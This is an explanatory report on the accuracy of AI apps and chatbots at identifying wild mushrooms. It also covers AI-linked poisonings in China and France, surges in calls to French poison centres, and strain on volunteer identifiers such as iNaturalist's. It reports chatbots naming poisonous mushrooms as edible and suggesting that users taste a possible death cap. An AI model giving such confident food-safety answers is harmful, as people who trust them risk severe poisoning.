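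## How reliable is AI advice on wild food?

AI tools can now identify many wild mushrooms from a photograph, but even the best make too many mistakes to be relied on when deciding what to eat. Chatbots usually include a warning with their answers, sometimes with a suggestion to consult a mycological society or iNaturalist.

### Early tests of apps

Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria had seen more poisonings after phone apps misidentified poisonous mushrooms as edible, so they tested three of the apps. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) used pictures of 78 specimens that people had sent to the state's poison centre or botanic gardens. An expert mycologist confirmed each species. Picture Mushroom identified 49% of the specimens correctly, while Mushroom Identificator and the iNaturalist app each identified 35%.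 The iNaturalist figure seems to describe the software's suggestions, not the labels that members agree on.

The ranking changed for death caps. Mushroom Identificator recognized 67% of them, Picture Mushroom 60% and iNaturalist 27%. An app's average score is a poor guide to how well it recognizes the species most likely to kill.

Picture Mushroom scored 49%, with a published 95% confidence interval of 0 to 100%. Based on the number of specimens alone, the interval would be about 38% to 60%. Three researchers ran each app separately, and they probably calculated the interval from their three scores. If so, those scores must have differed a great deal. Two people using the same app on the same mushroom may get different answers, perhaps because they choose or crop the photographs differently.

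Apps had similar trouble with poisonous plants. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* describes an earlier test by Otter and colleagues in which Plant Net identified eight of 17 toxic species and Plant Snap identified one. In the newer study, no app consistently identified foxglove or enchanter's nightshade.

### Tests in 2026

A 2026 study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of close to 60 mushroom species. According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One result identified a mushroom as an apple. About two photographs per species is enough to rank the tools but too few to show whether any of them reliably recognizes a death cap.

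If the photographs were equally hard, an error rate of one in seven is a great improvement on 2023, but it is still high for deciding what to eat. Suppose the best tool misidentifies one toxic mushroom in seven, and half of those wrong answers name an edible species. It would then call about 7% of toxic mushrooms edible. If one find in ten is a toxic lookalike, as in the earlier calculation, about 1 in 130 of the mushrooms it calls edible would be toxic. Someone who relied on it for ten meals a year, each from a single find, would eat a toxic mushroom about once every 13 years.

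The newspaper also reports that users may not notice how doubtful a result is, because the software produces a ranked list of probabilities but the screen shows only one name. Accuracy drops sharply when undergrowth hides part of the mushroom, the light is poor, or the mushroom is still a button. The walker's picture is one of these difficult cases because fallen leaves cover the base of the stem.

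In September 2026 the software company Quesma published a test of the models behind popular chatbots. It used 1,040 photographs of 55 edible and poisonous species that grow in Poland and elsewhere in Europe. Each model had to reply with only five Latin names, starting with the most likely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash put the right species first for 65% of the photographs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 54% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for 51%. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so Gemini's lead is probably real, but Astra and Fable may be equally good.

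General ability doesn't predict these scores well. Gemini 3.8 Flash easily beat Astra, although Astra is far better known for mathematics and puzzles and costs more than four times as much to run. Quesma suggests that the task depends more on knowledge than on intelligence.

Quesma's second score appears to count an answer as correct if any of the model's five names is the right species. Gemini scored 85%, Astra 73% and Fable 70%. A list of five is more useful to a forager than one name, because a single poisonous species on it is reason enough to throw the mushroom away. But each model's list omitted the true species for at least 15% of photographs, so a list of five edible species doesn't show that a mushroom is safe to eat.

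The photographs came from FungiTastic, a collection that Czech researchers built from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, which Quesma describes as a citizen science project with labels verified by experts. Quesma therefore scored the chatbots against amateurs' records. It reports that running all nine models on the photographs cost less than $60, so a mycological society with a good set of verified pictures could afford to test the models on its local species.

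The results may overstate the models' accuracy. FungiTastic already existed, so the companies may have trained on some of its photographs. People who contribute to a fungus atlas probably also take better pictures than beginners do. And a test of European species is weak evidence of how the same models would do in Guizhou.

### Names with warnings attached

A model allowed to return only five names cannot express doubt, so Quesma ran a second test with 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species. It asked "What mushroom is that?" and let the models answer freely. Among the 3,240 answers from nine models, Quesma found one dangerous misidentification with no warning, in which Gemini called a poisonous brown roll-rim a shiitake.

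Quesma counted four more errors as similarly serious, although those answers included some caution. Claude Fable 5.1 made two of them with chestnut dapperlings, and Claude Sonnet 5 made the other two with yellow knights. Sources disagree on whether the yellow knight is deadly or edible, so the answer key is open to dispute for that species.

The overall result of one in 3,240 is less reassuring than it seems because it combines nine models, and the person asking uses only one. Gemini's result was one in 360, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.5%.

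The figure also leaves out the many answers that named an edible species and then told the user not to eat it. Quesma prints eight answers about the brown roll-rim. Five identify it as shiitake, two as scaly sawgill and one as shaggy parasol, all of which Quesma classes as edible. Seven of the eight include a warning. Someone who doubted the first chatbot and asked a second would probably have been given an edible species again, quite possibly the same one.

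The answers about a death cap photographed from above are more worrying. One of the nine gave the death cap as its first possibility. The other eight favored brittlegills, a group that includes many edible species, and seven of these answers named at least one edible species. Quesma labels two of the eight "names a genus only", but the genus they named is wrong. One of the two did mention the death cap and tell the user to check the base of the stem.

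Four of the nine answers also mentioned tasting a small piece, and two listed this among the checks the user should make. Experienced collectors do taste brittlegills and spit them out, but only once they know the mushroom is a brittlegill. Tasting is a bad suggestion for someone who may be holding a death cap. Quesma's scoring doesn't penalize it because the same answers included a warning not to eat the mushroom.

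A good identifier asks for more evidence when a photograph isn't enough, and Quesma measured how often the models did so.

| Model | Right first name, five-name test | Right species in free answers, poisonous mushrooms | Asked for more evidence when right | Asked for more evidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 32% | 88% | 100% |
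| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 47% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 34% | 51% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 17% | 31% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 26% | 67% | 95% |

The first two columns of figures come from different sets of photographs, so the difference between them isn't due only to letting a model answer freely. Quesma says that Astra's accuracy fell from 54% to 32% in free answers, but the 54% matches its score on all 1,040 photographs, including those of edible species. Part of the drop may come from the choice of mushrooms, and part probably comes from Astra not committing to an answer, which is what a forager should want.

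Gemini names the most species correctly, but its wrong answers are the least likely to include a request for more evidence. If the rates in the table apply to the same 360 photographs, about half of Gemini's answers contain no request, and about 14% of those are wrong. All of Astra's wrong answers included a request, so its rare answers without one were all correct. But 88% of its correct answers also included a request, so a request is little indication that the name is wrong. The requests are still a useful reminder that identifying nearly every mushroom takes more than one photograph.

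The test has an important gap because it asks "What mushroom is that?", while the walker wants to know whether to eat the mushroom. A model might be more careful when asked about eating it, or it might give a one-word verdict. Companies can also build apps on these models that show only the name. According to Quesma, a developer who leaves the model no room for warnings becomes responsible for giving them, and this seems right.

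### Where chatbots send people

Quesma prints 25 of the free answers in full, and ten of them refer the user to a mycological society, iNaturalist or a similar group. Four name iNaturalist, and two name Mushroom Observer, a website where people record and identify fungi. Quesma picked the examples by hand, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots make such referrals. They do show that several chatbots offer amateur communities as the safeguard for answers they can't guarantee.

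Some of these referrals are very good. One model couldn't identify some white mushrooms growing in grass, so it advised the user to photograph the top, the gills, the whole side and the dug-up base of the stem, and to note the location and habitat. Following this advice would give identifiers far more information than a single snapshot.

Another answer recommends "an expert-verified forum like Mushroom Observer or iNaturalist". But iNaturalist is not expert-verified, because a beginner's vote counts as much as an expert's. A user who believed the description could mistake iNaturalist's Research Grade label for a specialist's approval. The answer does add that a qualified expert should confirm any wild mushroom's identity in person before someone eats it. A mycological society is therefore a better referral for someone who plans to eat a mushroom, since its members can handle the specimen.

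Quesma tested what the models wrote, but a referral protects people only if they follow it. In the tissue-sample experiment described earlier, a general warning about AI mistakes barely helped. A more specific warning, such as "Do not eat this," may work better. But a reply with that warning often also names an edible species and confidently lists matching features, and a hungry reader may remember those instead.

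### Poisonings in 2026

The family in Guizhou who ate a mushroom that AI had called non-toxic is one of several such cases in China. 新浪网's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU……遇事不决问AI？* (2026) reports poisonings in several places after residents used AI photo recognition to judge wild mushrooms. Local disease-control offices told the public not to use such tools to decide whether a mushroom is edible. In Zhejiang province, a man cooked mushrooms that AI had cleared and went into intensive care with acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown, according to 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026).

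The Zhejiang report then tested several AI tools on one mushroom photograph. Some called it poisonous, some named a genus and some explained how to identify it, but all included a safety note. The people who fell ill may have ignored a similar note or used tools that gave none. The reports give only the verdicts these people received, so it isn't clear whether better warnings would have helped.

Photographs leave out evidence, which is a reason not to rely on AI to identify wild food. One of the specialists 张 and 胡 interviewed gives the example of a poisonous mushroom that closely resembles an oyster mushroom but glows at night, which a daytime picture won't show. 张 and 胡 also quote a computer scientist, Xu Peng, who argues against relying on AI because it works with probabilities and can never be 100% right. That is a weaker reason, because it would rule out human identifiers too.

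An AI that wrongly calls a mushroom non-toxic can also do harm after the meal. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoning by amatoxins, the toxins in death caps. Patients feel well for eight to ten hours on average, and occasionally for more than a day. Vomiting and diarrhea follow and then ease, while the liver damage gets worse. Patients often don't connect the illness with a mushroom they ate a day or two earlier. If an AI has told them the mushroom was harmless, they have one more reason not to make the connection, and may reach hospital later.

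### Did AI cause the rise in France?

France has better figures than China because its poison centres report cases to ANSES, the national food and health safety agency. Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026) reports nearly 500 poisonings in September 2026 and more than 200 in the first part of October. Landais's *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (2026) gives the combined total under a headline about why people shouldn't ask ChatGPT whether their mushrooms are edible.

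The sharpest rise was in the southwestern region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine, where the Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 cases in October 2026, compared with 74 in October 2025. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reports that the head of the centre, Magali Labadie, wants people to stop using apps to approve a harvest. The article's headline attributes the surge to AI.

Service-Public says poison centres found that, in some mushroom poisonings, a wrong name from an AI recognition app had contributed to the confusion between species. But the poisoning totals don't show how many people had consulted an AI, and they include every mushroom poisoning, even those from spoiled or undercooked edible mushrooms.

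Weather can greatly change the number of mushroom poisonings. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien (2022) reports that poison centres had counted just over 60 cases since the start of September that year, compared with 330 in the same period of 2021. ANSES attributed the very low numbers in summer 2022 to heat and drought, while a rainy summer in 2021 had brought an early harvest. Euronews (2023) reported twice as many cases since the beginning of August as in the same period of 2022, again after rain. The fivefold difference between 2021 and 2022 is larger than the rise in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, and few people can have been using chatbots to identify mushrooms in either year.

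The size of the harvest matters for the same reason. If more people pick mushrooms, or each person picks more, poisonings should rise even if everyone is as careful as before. Le Quotidien du Médecin describes an earlier autumn in which good conditions brought more people out to pick, and poison centres recorded 493 cases in two weeks. Between July and early October of that year, the weekly number had varied from 4 to 90. By comparison, a season with 700 cases in about six weeks is busy but not extraordinary.

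Longer comparisons don't show a clear break either. French poison centres recorded 10,625 cases from 2010 to 2017, or about 1,300 a year, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Connexion's *Wild mushroom poisoning on increase in France* (2025) reports 1,363 cases in the second half of 2024 and around 500 between July and late September 2025. September 2026 alone had nearly as many cases as that July-to-September period, but a dry summer followed by a wet September could also produce such a rise.

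Regional counts are also less steady than they look, because one shared meal can produce several cases. More than half of the cases from 2010 to 2017 came from meals that poisoned at least two people. Reporting may have changed too. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) describes thousands of people calling poison centres after AI answers alarmed them, and some may have reported mild cases that would once have gone unrecorded.

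The only measured share of poisonings linked to apps dates from before chatbots became popular. The Connexion (2023) reports that smartphone apps played a part in 30 of the 1,923 poisonings in the second half of 2022, or 1.6%. It also mentions two deaths but does not make clear whether the people who died had used an app.

Cases in Nouvelle-Aquitaine rose from 74 in October 2025 to 211 in October 2026. AI could explain the whole increase only if it were involved in about 65% of the October 2026 cases, roughly 40 times its share in 2022. If a better harvest alone would have doubled the count to 148, AI would have to explain the other 63 cases, or 30% of the total. The 2022 share is probably too low for today, because far more people now use AI and because the centres could count only the cases in which they learned about the app. Still, staff who ask callers how they identified the mushroom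 would notice if two-thirds of them mentioned AI.

Asking every caller about AI use would be an easy improvement, but the share who had used it would need to be compared with the share among all foragers. If 30% of poisoned foragers had used AI, it would be no more dangerous than whatever the others rely on if 30% of all foragers use it, but much more dangerous if only 5% do. Until somebody collects both figures, Labadie's suspicion is reasonable, but the headline blaming AI for the surge goes beyond the evidence.

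### What ANSES advises

ANSES advises people not to eat a mushroom they have identified with a smartphone app, because the risk of error is high. It gave this advice in 2020, and French officials were still repeating it in the autumn of 2026. The advice mentions only apps, but the reason applies equally to a chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph. Tools have improved since 2020, but the advice is still right because even the best of them can't identify a mushroom with the certainty needed to eat it safely.

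The Connexion reports that, besides its warning about software, the agency cautions against treating collectors' guides as completely trustworthy. It tells people to pick only mushrooms they know perfectly, to take the whole specimen, and to photograph the harvest before cooking so that doctors can use the photo if anyone falls ill.

Service-Public, relaying ANSES, says that anyone with the slightest doubt about their harvest should have a pharmacist or a mycological association check it. This advice depends on people recognizing their doubt. A confident answer from a chatbot can remove that doubt even if the mushroom is dangerous, leaving the person with no reason to have it checked. A better rule would be to treat any mushroom the eater could name only with AI's help as doubtful.

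AI can still be useful for deciding what to throw away, since a false alarm wastes only a meal. 千龙网 reports that a woman in Hong Kong noticed an unfamiliar small crab in a cooked seafood dish and asked an AI about it. The AI identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw out the whole plate.

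## Can volunteers keep up with what AI sends them?

Volunteers could probably have time to check a small share of AI answers about mushrooms. But the few people who know the difficult species would have to do most of the work, often in the same few weeks of autumn. Some chatbots already send users to mycological societies and iNaturalist, and iNaturalist's identifiers have a large backlog of their own.

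### Who does the identifying

Only a small fraction of iNaturalist's users regularly identify other people's finds, according to iNaturalist, and a few of them make most of the identifications. *Community involvement in natural history* (Warburton, Ascher and colleagues, 2025) counts the identifications of insects, which make up a quarter of the site's observations. The top 500 insect identifiers had made 49 million identifications, and the top 100 accounted for about half of all identifications. Co-author John Ascher, a researcher based in Singapore, had verified 1.7 million identifications of bees, wasps and their relatives. At ten seconds each, that would take about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

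The load is also growing. The average insect identifier made 54 identifications in 2014 and 322 in 2024.

Other figures on how well the site is coping are mixed. Warburton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Campbell and colleagues, which found that the time an observation took to reach Research Grade fell from one year in 2011 to four hours in 2021. They credit identifiers supported by computer vision. But the share of insect observations at Research Grade fell from 69% at the end of 2011 to 58% at the end of 2024.

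These findings are compatible because the first covers only observations that reach Research Grade. Easy ones get there quickly, while difficult ones may take months or never get there, so a typical time can be misleading. For the paintbrush wildflowers discussed earlier, the median time to Research Grade was 3.5 days when computer vision supplied the first name, but *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* gives a mean of just over four months. Without computer vision, the mean was more than five months. A walker who wants to eat a mushroom they picked can't wait that long, and even 3.5 days may be too late.

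The share of insect observations at Research Grade is falling partly because there are too few identifiers. But volunteers have also had less time to agree on recent observations, and some insects can't be identified from a photograph. Only 13% of flea observations had reached Research Grade, for example, and more volunteers wouldn't necessarily change that.

### The backlog

By October 2025, iNaturalist was receiving over 6 million observations a month from about 400,000 contributors, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Warburton and colleagues project that the total number of insect observations will more than double between the end of 2024 and 2028, greatly outstripping the current capacity to identify them.

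Members had noticed the strain by August 2025. In the forum thread *Identifications taking longer?*, one wrote that easy birds such as great blue herons, which others used to identify within hours, now went unidentified for days or weeks. Another found in the site's statistics that new observations had risen sharply, while the number the community identified had stayed about the same. Part of the delay was seasonal, since many identifiers in the northern hemisphere spend the summer outdoors making their own observations, and mushroom identifiers do the same in autumn.

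The thread's author found 269,000 observations awaiting identification in a single county, more than a third of the county's total. In New England, the organizer of an identification drive wrote in *90234 and the glorious conclusion* that the number of plant observations with a species name but no Research Grade had almost doubled in two years. Many of these need only one more person to agree before they reach Research Grade, so a careless click does the most harm there.

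In *Blog Post Discussion*, a member interpreted the statistics as showing about 4 million fungal observations in the queue with a label no more specific than a genus. A genus is often enough for an ecologist but not for a forager.

Volunteers can never clear some of this backlog by naming the species. The same California county had 660 observations of Jerusalem crickets, which people can't identify to species from most photographs. Members can vote that a broader label is as good as it can be, but they have to open and judge each observation separately.

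Poor evidence was also the main complaint in iNaturalist's December 2025 survey of identifiers. Nearly 2,500 people responded, each with at least 2,000 identifications. According to WA Naturalists' Club, they said their biggest difficulty was blurry or otherwise inadequate photographs, and they felt overwhelmed by the number of observations and the lack of active identifiers. They still enjoyed the work, most often rating it 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

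That is encouraging, but the survey reached only people who had made thousands of identifications, so it missed anyone who gave up early. It also left out the flood of notifications that prolific identifiers receive, which several members thought was among the worst problems. One member in the 2025 thread came back after a few days away to 567 notifications.

A sudden flood of poor observations can also lead volunteers to do less afterwards. During the 2025 City Nature Challenge, participants in Cochabamba, Bolivia, uploaded so many poor observations that identifiers elsewhere tried to help. By one member's count, only 4% of the city's observations from that event and 12% of those from its 2023 event had reached Research Grade by August. One volunteer spent about two months on the 2025 observations and regretted it. Another, a specialist, called the event "a tipping point" and stopped trying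 to identify everything in their group and area. The specialist now mostly corrects wrong Research Grade labels, which takes less time but helps learners less.

These accounts come from people who chose to join a discussion about delays, so they don't show how many identifiers cut back. But they are a reason not to assume that volunteers will work through a surge and then carry on as before.

### The overload at France's poison centres

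The clearest measurements of overload from AI referrals come from a professional service, the Paris poison centre. Google introduced AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in France on 23 July 2026. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the centre, told the news agency AFP that calls then rose abruptly, by as much as 100% or more. In at least half the calls, people said they had consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologized for calling about something that seemed harmless, but the AI had frightened them and given them the centre's number.

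People asked, for example, whether they could eat a yogurt one day past its date or a salad that had contained a slug, according to an AFP report on the Canadian news site Noovo Info. In July and August, calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. By late November, the head of the Marseille centre, Katharina von Fabeck, put the recent increase there at 140%.

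This is better evidence about AI than the mushroom poisoning totals, because callers told staff what had prompted them to call. The Paris figures are also consistent with each other: if calls double, the additional calls make up half of the new total, and about half of callers mentioned an online search or a chatbot. But some of those people would have called anyway, and there is no comparable share from before July, so AI may account for somewhat less than the whole increase.

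Calls about harmless cases are dangerous because they occupy the people who also answer urgent calls. Von Fabeck says her centre has only one line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. The centre receives 40 calls an hour between 6:30 and 10 p.m., and only one person is on duty at night. Staff also have to code and file a record of every call.

A simple queueing model shows why waits can grow much faster than the number of calls. Suppose one person answers calls in the order they arrive, calls come at random, and each takes five minutes on average but varies in length. If λ is the number of calls an hour and μ is the number that the person can handle (here 12), the average wait in hours is

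λ ÷ [μ(μ − λ)].

The last column of the table shows what would happen if one call an hour were urgent and went to the front of the queue without interrupting the call in progress.

| Calls per hour | Average wait in order of arrival | Average wait for an urgent call that goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 3½ minutes | about 2 minutes |
| 10 (up 100%) | 25 minutes | about 4½ minutes |
| 12 (up 140%) | keeps growing | about 5½ minutes |

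Doubling the calls makes the average wait seven times as long. At 12 calls an hour, one person on a night shift has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue keeps growing. These numbers are invented, not estimates for Marseille, but they suggest that a separate line for doctors would help a great deal even if the total number of calls stayed the same.

On 14 October the centres' association asked the health ministry for €2 million a year, and the ministry told AFP that it was studying solutions. The centres were also considering adding information to their websites and playing a recorded message asking people without symptoms to call back during working hours. Belgium's poison centre had already changed its website, but it was too early to know whether this had worked. A doctor had written to Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude asking them to improve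 their tools' answers, and had received no reply by late November.

A recorded message is risky when mushrooms are involved, because someone who has eaten a death cap may feel well for hours. Having no symptoms is therefore a bad reason to postpone a question about an unidentified mushroom, even though it is a good reason to postpone one about yogurt. Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, says that the centres' warning shouldn't discourage people from calling when they really suspect poisoning.

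The AI companies face the same difficulty. Giving out the centre's number seems cautious in each conversation, and if one caller in a thousand is in danger, it may save that person's life. But the other 999 calls make other people wait. A chatbot could ask what the person ate, how much and when before recommending a call, and still send every suspected mushroom poisoning straight to the centre.

### What a million answers would require

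Suppose chatbots give one million answers a month about wild mushrooms, and 1% of the people who receive them ask a community to check. If each check takes an expert three minutes, the work comes to

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 3 ÷ 60 = 500 hours a month.

That workload is about three full-time jobs, or half an hour a day for 33 volunteers, and it covers only one opinion on each find. The earlier calculation suggested that a forager might need four independent opinions when the lookalike is deadly. Many more people might also ask for a check.

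| Share of answers referred | Hours a month, one opinion each | Hours a month, four opinions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The ten thousand referrals a month in the top row would add only one for every 600 observations that iNaturalist already receives. Volunteers could easily handle them if any volunteer could check any referral.

But a person who can identify herons can't help with a pale *Amanita*. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 referrals need a specialist in such mushrooms, each needs four opinions, and 50 people are qualified to give them. Each specialist would then work four hours a month. If half of the year's referrals arrived in September and October, each would work 12 hours a month during that period, when specialists want to be out looking for mushrooms themselves.

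An enthusiast could manage even 12 hours a month. It is harder to answer before the mushroom rots or the asker loses patience. A worldwide list of 50 specialists may also include only one or two who know the species in the wood where the walker found the mushroom. Three minutes is optimistic if the identifier has to ask for a picture of the stem base and come back later to look at it.

The volunteers wouldn't control the number of referrals. A company could raise the share from 1% to 5% by changing a sentence in its chatbot's standard advice. This would cost the company almost nothing and give the community five times as much work. The French centres learned how quickly such an increase can happen. They can ask a ministry for money, but a mushroom club can only recruit more members or stop answering.

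### Cheap to produce, costly to check

In Quesma's mushroom test, each AI answer cost less than two-thirds of a cent. Three minutes of an expert's time at $40 an hour would cost $2, about 300 times as much. Volunteers are unpaid, but their time is just as limited.

Checking a chatbot's identification of a mushroom takes longer than producing it, because the chatbot can give a fluent answer without establishing that it is true. The volunteer has to look for the gills, consider the lookalikes and decide whether the photograph shows enough. A wrong answer may take longer to check than a right one, because the volunteer also has to work out what the mushroom is or explain why nobody can tell.

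iNaturalist's voting formula adds to the volunteers' work, because it takes three people to outvote one wrong suggestion that a user accepted with a click. Many observers don't realize they are asking for anyone's time. One identifier in the 2025 thread had met otherwise smart people who had "absolutely no idea human beings were involved", and suggested telling newcomers that each confirmed identification takes the time of at least two other people.

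Communities that work with text met this problem early. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. Thousands of them had swamped the volunteers. Moderators explained that the answers were often wrong but looked plausible, so people who knew the subject had to read them closely to find the mistakes. The temporary ban became a standing policy, but it was hard to enforce. In 2023 many moderators went on strike after the company restricted their power to remove posts they suspected were AI-written. The company argued that moderators were wrongly accusing people of using AI.

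Wikipedia's English-language editors adopted a narrower rule. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that someone posted AI text without reviewing it. These signs include remarks addressed to the chatbot's user and references to publications that don't exist. Administrators can spot them much faster than they can check every claim in an article. The rule doesn't catch AI text that somebody has tidied up, but it keeps the most careless submissions from using up the editors' time.

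A mushroom community couldn't solve its problem by banning AI answers. The walker has found a real mushroom and faces a real danger whether or not they have consulted a chatbot, and turning them away would leave them with only the chatbot's answer. But a community can borrow from Wikipedia the idea of a quick test before an expert makes a judgement. It could decline to identify any mushroom for eating unless the asker supplies the location and clear pictures of the gills, the whole stem and the dug-up base. A volunteer with little training could apply that rule in seconds. The emergency group on Facebook already requires certain details before its experts begin, although it has to help even when the evidence is poor.

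### What AI sorting could save

AI could also reduce the volunteers' work by directing finds to the right people. On iNaturalist, specialists have trouble finding an observation with no name, and even a broad label such as "Fungi" makes them more likely to see it. Volunteers spend a lot of time adding these labels, and the first week of iNaturalist's 2025–26 identification drive focused on this task. Software can suggest a broad group immediately, and a mistake at that level is usually easy to spot.

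The shorter time to Research Grade and the quicker results for paintbrushes are evidence that computer vision helps, but both measure how long observations wait, not how many hours people work. Warburton and colleagues judge that, for insects, computer vision doesn't yet reduce experts' workload on balance, because people have to correct its repeated mistakes. This is a reasonable judgement, not a measurement, and it is based partly on discussion groups, where complaints are likely to be over-represented. They also point out that the software can't help with species it hasn't learned, so each newly recorded species needs a human expert. One identifier told them that this was the most enjoyable part of the work.

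Software may be more useful for finding probable mistakes than for proposing names, but volunteers benefit only if the list it produces is short enough to work through. iNaturalist has a filter that finds observations whose labels are unlikely according to a model of where the species lives. A member tried it on a 2024 event in Cochabamba, got a list of 49 observations and resolved to clear them all. For the city's 2025 City Nature Challenge, the same filter returned about 23,000.

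Sorting referrals by risk could help volunteers see more of the dangerous ones in the same time. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 monthly referrals in the earlier example involve a poisonous mushroom that a chatbot has called edible, and volunteers have only 100 hours, enough to check 2,000 referrals. If they check referrals in order of arrival, they will see about 40 of the dangerous ones. If software first selects the 2,000 most worrying referrals, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the volunteers will see 180.

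The software would leave 20 dangerous mushrooms among the 8,000 that nobody checks, or 1 in 400. Telling those 8,000 people that their finds are safe would be reckless, so they should hear that no person has checked the mushroom and that they shouldn't eat it. Most of them would throw away good food, but the software's misses would hurt only people who ignored the advice.

The chatbot could save volunteers still more time by asking for better evidence before it refers anyone. If the walker's photograph doesn't show the base of the stem, an identifier will first ask for one that does. The chatbot can ask just as well, and if the walker left the base in the ground, it can tell them to discard the mushroom without involving a volunteer.

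## Do the checks weaken when people ask chatbots instead?

If a chatbot persuades the walker to throw the mushroom away, no volunteer has to look at it. That saves volunteers time this autumn, but communities find many of their future identifiers among the people who ask them questions. Chatbots could weaken a community by reducing the number of people who ask, the number who go on to identify finds for others, or existing identifiers' skill or reasons to help.

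Most of the evidence comes from programmers. It suggests that newcomers who ask once and never return are a more serious problem than a fall in the number of questions. There is much less evidence for naturalists, and some of it points the other way.

### Are fewer people asking?

Stack Overflow, the programming site that banned ChatGPT's answers, received many fewer new questions and answers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow's weekly posts with those on four sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were mathematics sites, and the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Comparing the sites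 over the same weeks removes the effects of anything that affected all of them equally.

Relative to the other sites, Stack Overflow's posts (questions and answers combined) fell by 15% on average over the first six months and by about 25% towards the end. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, and the statistical evidence for that fall was weaker.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) reached a similar conclusion using different comparisons. They estimated that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic. Questions on its 50 most popular topics also fell compared with the same months a year earlier, and they fell most on topics where ChatGPT had plenty of public code to train on.

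The number of questions has since fallen much further. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), people asked roughly 1.34 million questions in 2022, 109,000 in 2025 and 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026. They asked 1,442 in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

ChatGPT can't explain all of the fall in questions. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number was already falling before late 2022, and that the 2023 moderators' strike also disrupted the site. Newcomers had long complained of a hostile welcome. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. But the yearly total fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three, so a continuation of the earlier decline is not a plausible explanation.

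Stack Overflow's head of community replied in October 2026, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that such predictions of the site's death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". This is a fair defence of the archive, but it is less reassuring for a community that identifies mushrooms, because someone still has to examine each new specimen, including the base of its stem.

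Programmers also have a good reason to switch that foragers lack. A programmer can run a chatbot's code and often see at once whether it works, while a forager can test a mushroom's name only by examining the specimen or eating it. Foragers should therefore want a human check more than programmers do, but they may not, as the case of the family in Guizhou shows.

### Why Reddit looks different

Burtch and colleagues found no decline in posts to Reddit's programming communities, even on topics where Stack Overflow was losing activity. They suggest that social bonds protected Reddit, since people go there for company as well as answers. If so, a mushroom club with forays and regular members should lose less activity to chatbots than a website that only identifies mushrooms.

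A larger study supports the finding about Reddit but doesn't test that explanation. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and technical support, with 90 hobby communities. They counted posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release and in the same months a year earlier. Relative to the hobby communities, posts to the advice communities rose by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.4% fall to a 14% rise.

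AI-written posts could have hidden a drop in posts written by people, so Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-text detectors on more than 270,000 posts from before and well after the release. They estimate that the share of AI-written posts rose by only two or three percentage points more in the advice groups than in the hobby groups.

They also criticize the Stack Overflow research, arguing that a comparison with other websites can't separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. To show how misleading a trend can be, they repeated their own analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Posts to the "curiosity" communities, which include one where people ask strangers to identify mysterious objects, fell by 18% relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling by about 18% a year before it too.

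The study is less informative about foragers than it first appears. It used hobby communities as its comparison group because a chatbot seemed unlikely to replace them. If knitters, houseplant growers and mushroom hunters had all started asking chatbots, the comparison group would also have shrunk, and the study would have understated any decline in the advice groups.

In *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common*, Newton (2026) reports that Reddit's traffic from search has fallen meaningfully and that the company expects daily users might drop by a low double-digit percentage by the end of 2026. Most of the lost visitors were probably only reading, but someone who never lands on a mushroom group while searching for a mushroom is unlikely to join it.

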